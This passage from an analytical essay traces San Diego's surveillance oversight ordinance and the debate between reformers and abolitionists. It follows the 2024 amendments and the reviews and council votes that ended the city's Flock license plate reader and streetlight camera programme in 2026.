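Irani also gives no figures on how much violence the block parties or mediation prevented. She judges the cameras by whether they deliver what their supporters promise, and a council would have to judge the alternatives the same way. Her point about the budget doesn't depend on the answer, because a city has to fund an alternative to find out whether it works.

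Irani does not think academics should settle such questions. She writes that experts who tell a community what to do replace a democratic process with their own recommendations. In San Diego, the coalition guided her research.

### Does oversight make surveillance respectable?

Some opponents of police surveillance think that ordinances like San Diego's do harm. Two Los Angeles organisers, Hamid Khan and Pete White, make this case in *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*. Khan founded the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, and White founded a group that works on housing and security. They criticise the American Civil Liberties Union's model law, which is related to the San Diego ordinance.

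Khan and White argue that under these laws, police write the disclosures and can make their own equipment look good. When New York required its police to publish reports on their surveillance tools, the police described all of them as harmless and valuable. Public hearings do not help much either. More than 98 per cent of commenters on a facial recognition system for the Los Angeles police opposed it, and the department adopted it anyway. Khan and White conclude that the process makes abusive technology acceptable as long as officials follow the steps, and that it uses up effort that could go into abolishing the technology.

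Irani and Alexander concede that ordinances guarantee nothing. They call them "tools for struggle and refusal" and warn that without constant organising, a community board may rubber-stamp what police propose. But they think the law gives people a way to organise against a technology where they had none before. It brings equipment into public view and slows purchases, so communities have time to learn about a device and resist it. It also gives people who have been surveilled a formal role in reviewing surveillance. They add that campaigning for the law strengthened the coalition, because people who joined out of concern for their own privacy learned how police treated poorer neighbourhoods.

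The disagreement is largely about what would happen without an ordinance. Khan and White can point out that their own organisations used grassroots pressure to make the Los Angeles police drop two predictive policing programmes. San Diego's first network was also switched off before the city had any oversight law. Irani and Alexander can reply that residents learned of those cameras only after police had begun using them. The early warning an ordinance provides seems useful even to an abolitionist, unless the hearings persuade people to accept surveillance they would otherwise have opposed.

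A harder argument to answer is Khan and White's claim that some surveillance is wrong even if most people approve of it. They compare it with racial segregation, which a large majority of white Americans once supported. Irani's 2019 conditions would protect the majority from a system that benefits a few, but they deal less with the reverse case, in which a majority feels safer because police watch a minority. Reserving board seats for groups that serve heavily policed communities gives those communities a voice, but the council can still outvote them.

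Irani's support for an ordinance is also in tension with a commentary she wrote in 2019. In it, she said that chasing data creep with democratic oversight was like trying to control "a black box that even system designers cannot completely understand". But she also backed the coalition's demand for a say in the design of the city's data systems, and ended by placing her hopes in organised citizens.

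The two views are compatible if oversight comes early enough. A council that refuses to buy a camera doesn't have to keep track of its data, so requiring a vote before purchase follows fairly directly from the idea that uncollected data are safest. The annual reviews she praised on KPBS, however, are meant to control a system that is already running, so her doubt applies fully to them, especially when a company holds the data. Irani and Alexander warned councilmembers that New York's police had lost control of their data to Palantir, a data analysis company.

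Irani has still defended the review powers. When San Diego's mayor later proposed cutting back the ordinance, she urged residents to hold officials to "the oversight powers we currently enjoy", in a statement quoted by EFF.

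## What did the surveillance ordinance require, and did it work?

The review powers that Irani defended took more than two years to become law. She sat on the steering committee of the coalition that wrote the first draft, and Councilmember Monica Montgomery Steppe sponsored it. On 15 July 2020 the coalition presented the draft to the council's Public Safety and Livable Neighborhoods Committee. The committee had already turned down a policy limited to streetlight data. It voted unanimously to have the city attorney put the coalition's draft into legal form and keep its substance.

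The full council first approved the ordinance in November 2020, but California's public-sector bargaining law required the city to negotiate with its unions, including those representing police, before final adoption. According to the City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*, a revised draft written after that vote, the council might have to reintroduce the ordinance if the talks changed it enough. The council adopted it in August 2022, 21 months after the first vote.

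The revised draft exempted the work officers did on federal task forces when the police chief had assigned them there, and the final law kept the exemption. An officer on a task force could use a new device without an impact report, a council vote or an entry in an annual report. That was a large gap, given the border activists' fears about deportation.

### How a technology gets approved

The ordinance covers any device or software meant to collect or analyse information that someone could link to a person or group. Its examples include plate readers, body-worn cameras, drones and gunshot detectors.

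Police who want plate readers must first explain them to the public. The draft ordinance required at least 72 hours' notice of a community meeting, in at least two languages. Officials were supposed to use the meeting to answer questions and learn how the technology might affect disadvantaged groups.

The department also writes two documents. One, the Surveillance Impact Report, explains how the device works, where police might put it, what it will cost and whether an outside company will hold the data. It also describes how other governments have fared with the same technology, including any abuses and court rulings. The department must list the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, and attach the public's comments with its replies.

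The Surveillance Use Policy includes rules on which job grades may search the data, how long the department keeps it, who else may receive it and what happens to staff who break them. Police had written their own procedure for the first camera network, but the ordinance requires the council to adopt the policy, which is then legally enforceable.

Both documents go to the chair of the Privacy Advisory Board before the department applies for a grant or asks companies for proposals. The board discusses the request at its next meeting and advises the council, which decides. The current test, in the City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 2, Article 10, Division 1* (2024), requires the council to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. The last condition is close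 to the "minimum surveillance" test that Irani described on KPBS in 2020.

Each year the department has to report how it used the technology, which outside bodies received data, what residents complained about, and whether there were breaches or violations of the policy. It also has to supply crime statistics that help residents judge whether the technology worked. The council can then renew, change or withdraw its approval.

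### The second network goes through the procedure

In 2023 the police proposed 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. Irani criticised the public meetings as hurried, and the Privacy Advisory Board also raised objections. Police replied that the law required them to get approval before they chose a vendor.

The draft supports the police on this point, since it told departments to notify the board before "soliciting proposals". The rule makes sense because a department that has already picked a product will tend to defend it. The first network had also shown the risk of presenting a council with only a finished deal.

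But the rule also made the impact report harder to write, because police had to describe costs, the manufacturer's product and the handling of data by outside companies before they knew which company they would use. The 2024 amendments eased this problem by requiring product descriptions only "if available" and costs only if the department knew them. Residents at the 2023 meetings could judge plate readers in general, but much of the later opposition was about one company.

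That company was Flock Safety. The council approved the project in 2023 and, late that year, a contract with Ubicquia that included Flock as a subcontractor, according to ABC 10 News. Ubicquia, the company from the first network, supplied the new cameras, and Flock supplied the plate readers and their searchable database. The board objected but could not block any of this because it is only advisory.

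In August 2023 the council gave departments a grace period of four years, instead of one, to get approval for technology the city had before 9 September 2022. The second network was new, so it had to go through the whole procedure before police could switch it on.

### What the 2024 amendments removed

Mayor Todd Gloria then asked for wider changes, which the council approved in January 2024. The stated aims were to fix "unintended administrative consequences" and make the law clearer and easier to carry out. Some of the changes were sensible. For example, an impact report on a firewall would tell most residents little, and the amended law exempts firewalls, along with search engines, emergency dispatch systems and equipment for detecting hazardous materials.

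Other exemptions affect policing more directly. One covers software that police use to analyse data from technology the council has already approved. Police could apparently run new software on an approved camera's footage without another review, the kind of change Irani and Alexander had warned about. The annual report must still list updates that expand what a device can do, but by then police may have used them for months.

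Another exemption covers databases that other government agencies manage, such as ARJIS, the San Diego region's shared police database. The amendments also define a "federal task force" to include collaborations between city and state employees. Read literally, this definition extends the task force exemption to work that involves no federal agency.

Two safeguards in the earlier draft are missing from the 2024 text, though the council may have dropped them before adopting the law in 2022. The draft guarded against data creep by ending a device's exemption if someone modified it for surveillance or used it for a different purpose. It also required annual reports to cover data shared within the city, whereas the 2024 text mentions only recipients outside it. In the first network, the sharing that caused the trouble was internal, from an energy and traffic programme to the police.

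Irani had urged residents to defend the existing oversight powers. The amendments kept the most important of these, the annual review, for the second network's plate readers.

### The 2025 review

The ordinance probably helped reveal that the police department shared license plate data with federal agencies, because it requires the annual report to name outside recipients and justify each disclosure.

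San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board found the report inadequate even after police had amended it. In its memo *PAB Review and Recommendation* (5 November 2025), the board advised the council to stop the use of plate readers until police had made further corrections. It also told the council that neither Flock nor the police department was complying with the ordinance.

A week later the council's Public Safety Committee voted 4–0 to reauthorise the readers anyway. Bremer (2025) reported in *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* that members did ask about federal access and immigration enforcement.

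The full council considered policies for 54 police technologies, including the streetlight cameras, on 9 December 2025. It approved 52 of them unanimously, including those for SWAT robots and vehicle trackers. The streetlight cameras passed 6–2 and the plate readers 5–3, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Sean Elo-Rivera and Henry Foster III were among those who voted against the readers, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). In *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network* (2025), Figueroa judged that Foster had been the programme's harshest critic on the council.

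Most of the people who spoke that evening opposed the readers. Police wrote the report, the public objected, and officials approved the technology after following the required steps, which looks a lot like what Khan and White predicted. The meeting also covered too many technologies. It lasted nearly six hours, an average of less than seven minutes for each one, and the two camera systems must have taken up most of that time.

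The police had a serious case, however. They told the council that the readers helped an understaffed department investigate and solve crimes, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). An automated news summary, Particle.news' *San Diego Panel Advances License-Plate Readers in Citywide Surveillance Reauthorization*, gives the department's figures as 600 investigations aided, more than 420 arrests, 440 stolen vehicles and four homicides solved. These figures are self-reported, and an investigation that the readers "aided" might have succeeded without them. But plate readers are well suited to finding stolen cars, so the vehicle figure is easier to believe than a general claim about safety.

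### Support falls away in 2026

The board changed its approach in the next round, agreeing unanimously on 30 April 2026 to write one report on the plate readers and another on the remaining 53 technologies, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026). A councilmember could then follow the board's advice on the readers without having to doubt everything else the police used.

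In June a majority of the council voted to continue the Flock contract, and Gloria supported the technology throughout the annual budget process. In September the American Civil Liberties Union's local foundation sued the city and its police department over the cameras.

Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the license plate readers several times, changed sides on 13 October, giving opponents a majority on the council (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*). He said federal immigration raids had frightened local communities, where many people worried that agents were using Flock's cameras. In his view, if people were afraid to take their children to school, the cameras were already doing harm, even without proof that agents were using them.

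Eight days later the Budget and Government Efficiency Committee voted to end the contract. The full council still had to agree, and Mayor Gloria could veto its decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). A veto looked likely, since he argued that month that limiting the plate readers would amount to "making life easier for criminals". On 9 November, Police Chief Scott Wahl was still defending the programme's safeguards in an interview with Aarons (2026, *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers*).

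### The internal affairs case

Three days after that interview, news broke that the police had used Flock to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim, with whom he was allegedly in an inappropriate relationship. According to the fuller account in NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the department did the tracking as part of an internal investigation of the officer, although some coverage suggested that a single officer had misused the cameras.

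A department spokeswoman defended the practice, saying that Internal Affairs had used plate readers in six investigations of specific misconduct allegations and that the rules allowed it. If she was right, the fault lay in the policy the council had adopted, which let police follow a crime victim's car in a personnel matter. Councilmembers were still unaware of this after three years of review.

The ordinance may have contributed to this blind spot. The early draft exempted technology that the city used "solely" for internal investigations of its employees. The 2024 text omits the word "solely", which makes it less clear whether the exemption covers a device that police use on both employees and the public. But the department defended itself by citing its authorised uses and does not seem to have relied on this exemption.

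Councilmembers Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support. Campillo still called the readers a proven tool against serious crime, but said his support had always depended on police being trustworthy with the data. He wanted the city to suspend the programme immediately and audit it. The council now had enough votes to override a veto.

On 13 November, Gloria promised not to use one. In a KPBS report republished as PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), he maintained that San Diego had some of the strongest safeguards in the country but admitted that Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust". He also said that every city investment had to justify its cost.

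### The votes of 16 November

The annual review was due in December, but Council President Joe LaCava brought it forward to 16 November because of the tracking case. After several hours of almost unanimous public opposition, the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorisation for plate readers and end the Flock contract. It then voted 5–2 to withdraw authorisation for the streetlight cameras.

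A year earlier, the streetlight cameras had received one more vote in favour than the plate readers. Some council members may have been more willing to keep the cameras because filming a street corner doesn't by itself build a searchable record of where every car has been. The council also renewed dozens of other police technologies on the evening of its decision, so its judgement on one system left most police surveillance as it was.

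Irani told the Union-Tribune that more and more people distinguished Flock's readers from the security camera on their own garage because the readers shared data around the country. Her explanation fits Whitburn's reversal and the growth of campaigns against Flock in other cities. Elo-Rivera similarly said that some of the most persistent critics were young people who understood the technology and had rational fears about it.

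It fits Campillo's reversal less well. He objected to what San Diego's own police had done with the data, which would have been just as troubling if none of it had left the city. The contract might well have ended without the tracking case, since opponents already had a majority, but Gloria could then have vetoed the decision.

In *Another Big Win Against Flock in San Diego* (Varela, 2026), Free Press, a national advocacy group that campaigns alongside one of the coalition's members, called the votes an organising victory for TRUST SD. The coalition deserves much of the credit. It had kept up its opposition through years of lost votes, and the ordinance it drafted gave the council an annual review at which to reconsider the programme. Without that review, opponents would have had to persuade the council to reopen a contract it had already approved. But at the 2025 review, the council kept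 the cameras running against the board's advice. The ordinance made it easier to end the programme once councilmembers wanted to, but did little to restrain them before then.

### The shutdown

The second network shut down much faster than the first. By noon on 17 November, every San Diego police officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing it down, according to the Union-Tribune article republished by PANA. Police kept whatever they had already saved as evidence. The city began working with Flock to delete everything else, and on 20 November the company confirmed that it had deactivated its services and disconnected them from the streetlights.

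KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reported the day after the vote that the cameras would stay on the poles for the time being. Ubicquia agreed to take them down at no cost to the city, but in 2020 it had demanded payment before it would stop the old cameras from recording.

Gloria kept his promise not to veto the decision. In early December, Ludy (2026) reported in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* that the city would remove the cameras by 1 February 2027. There was no public sign by then of a contract dispute or a plan to replace the network.
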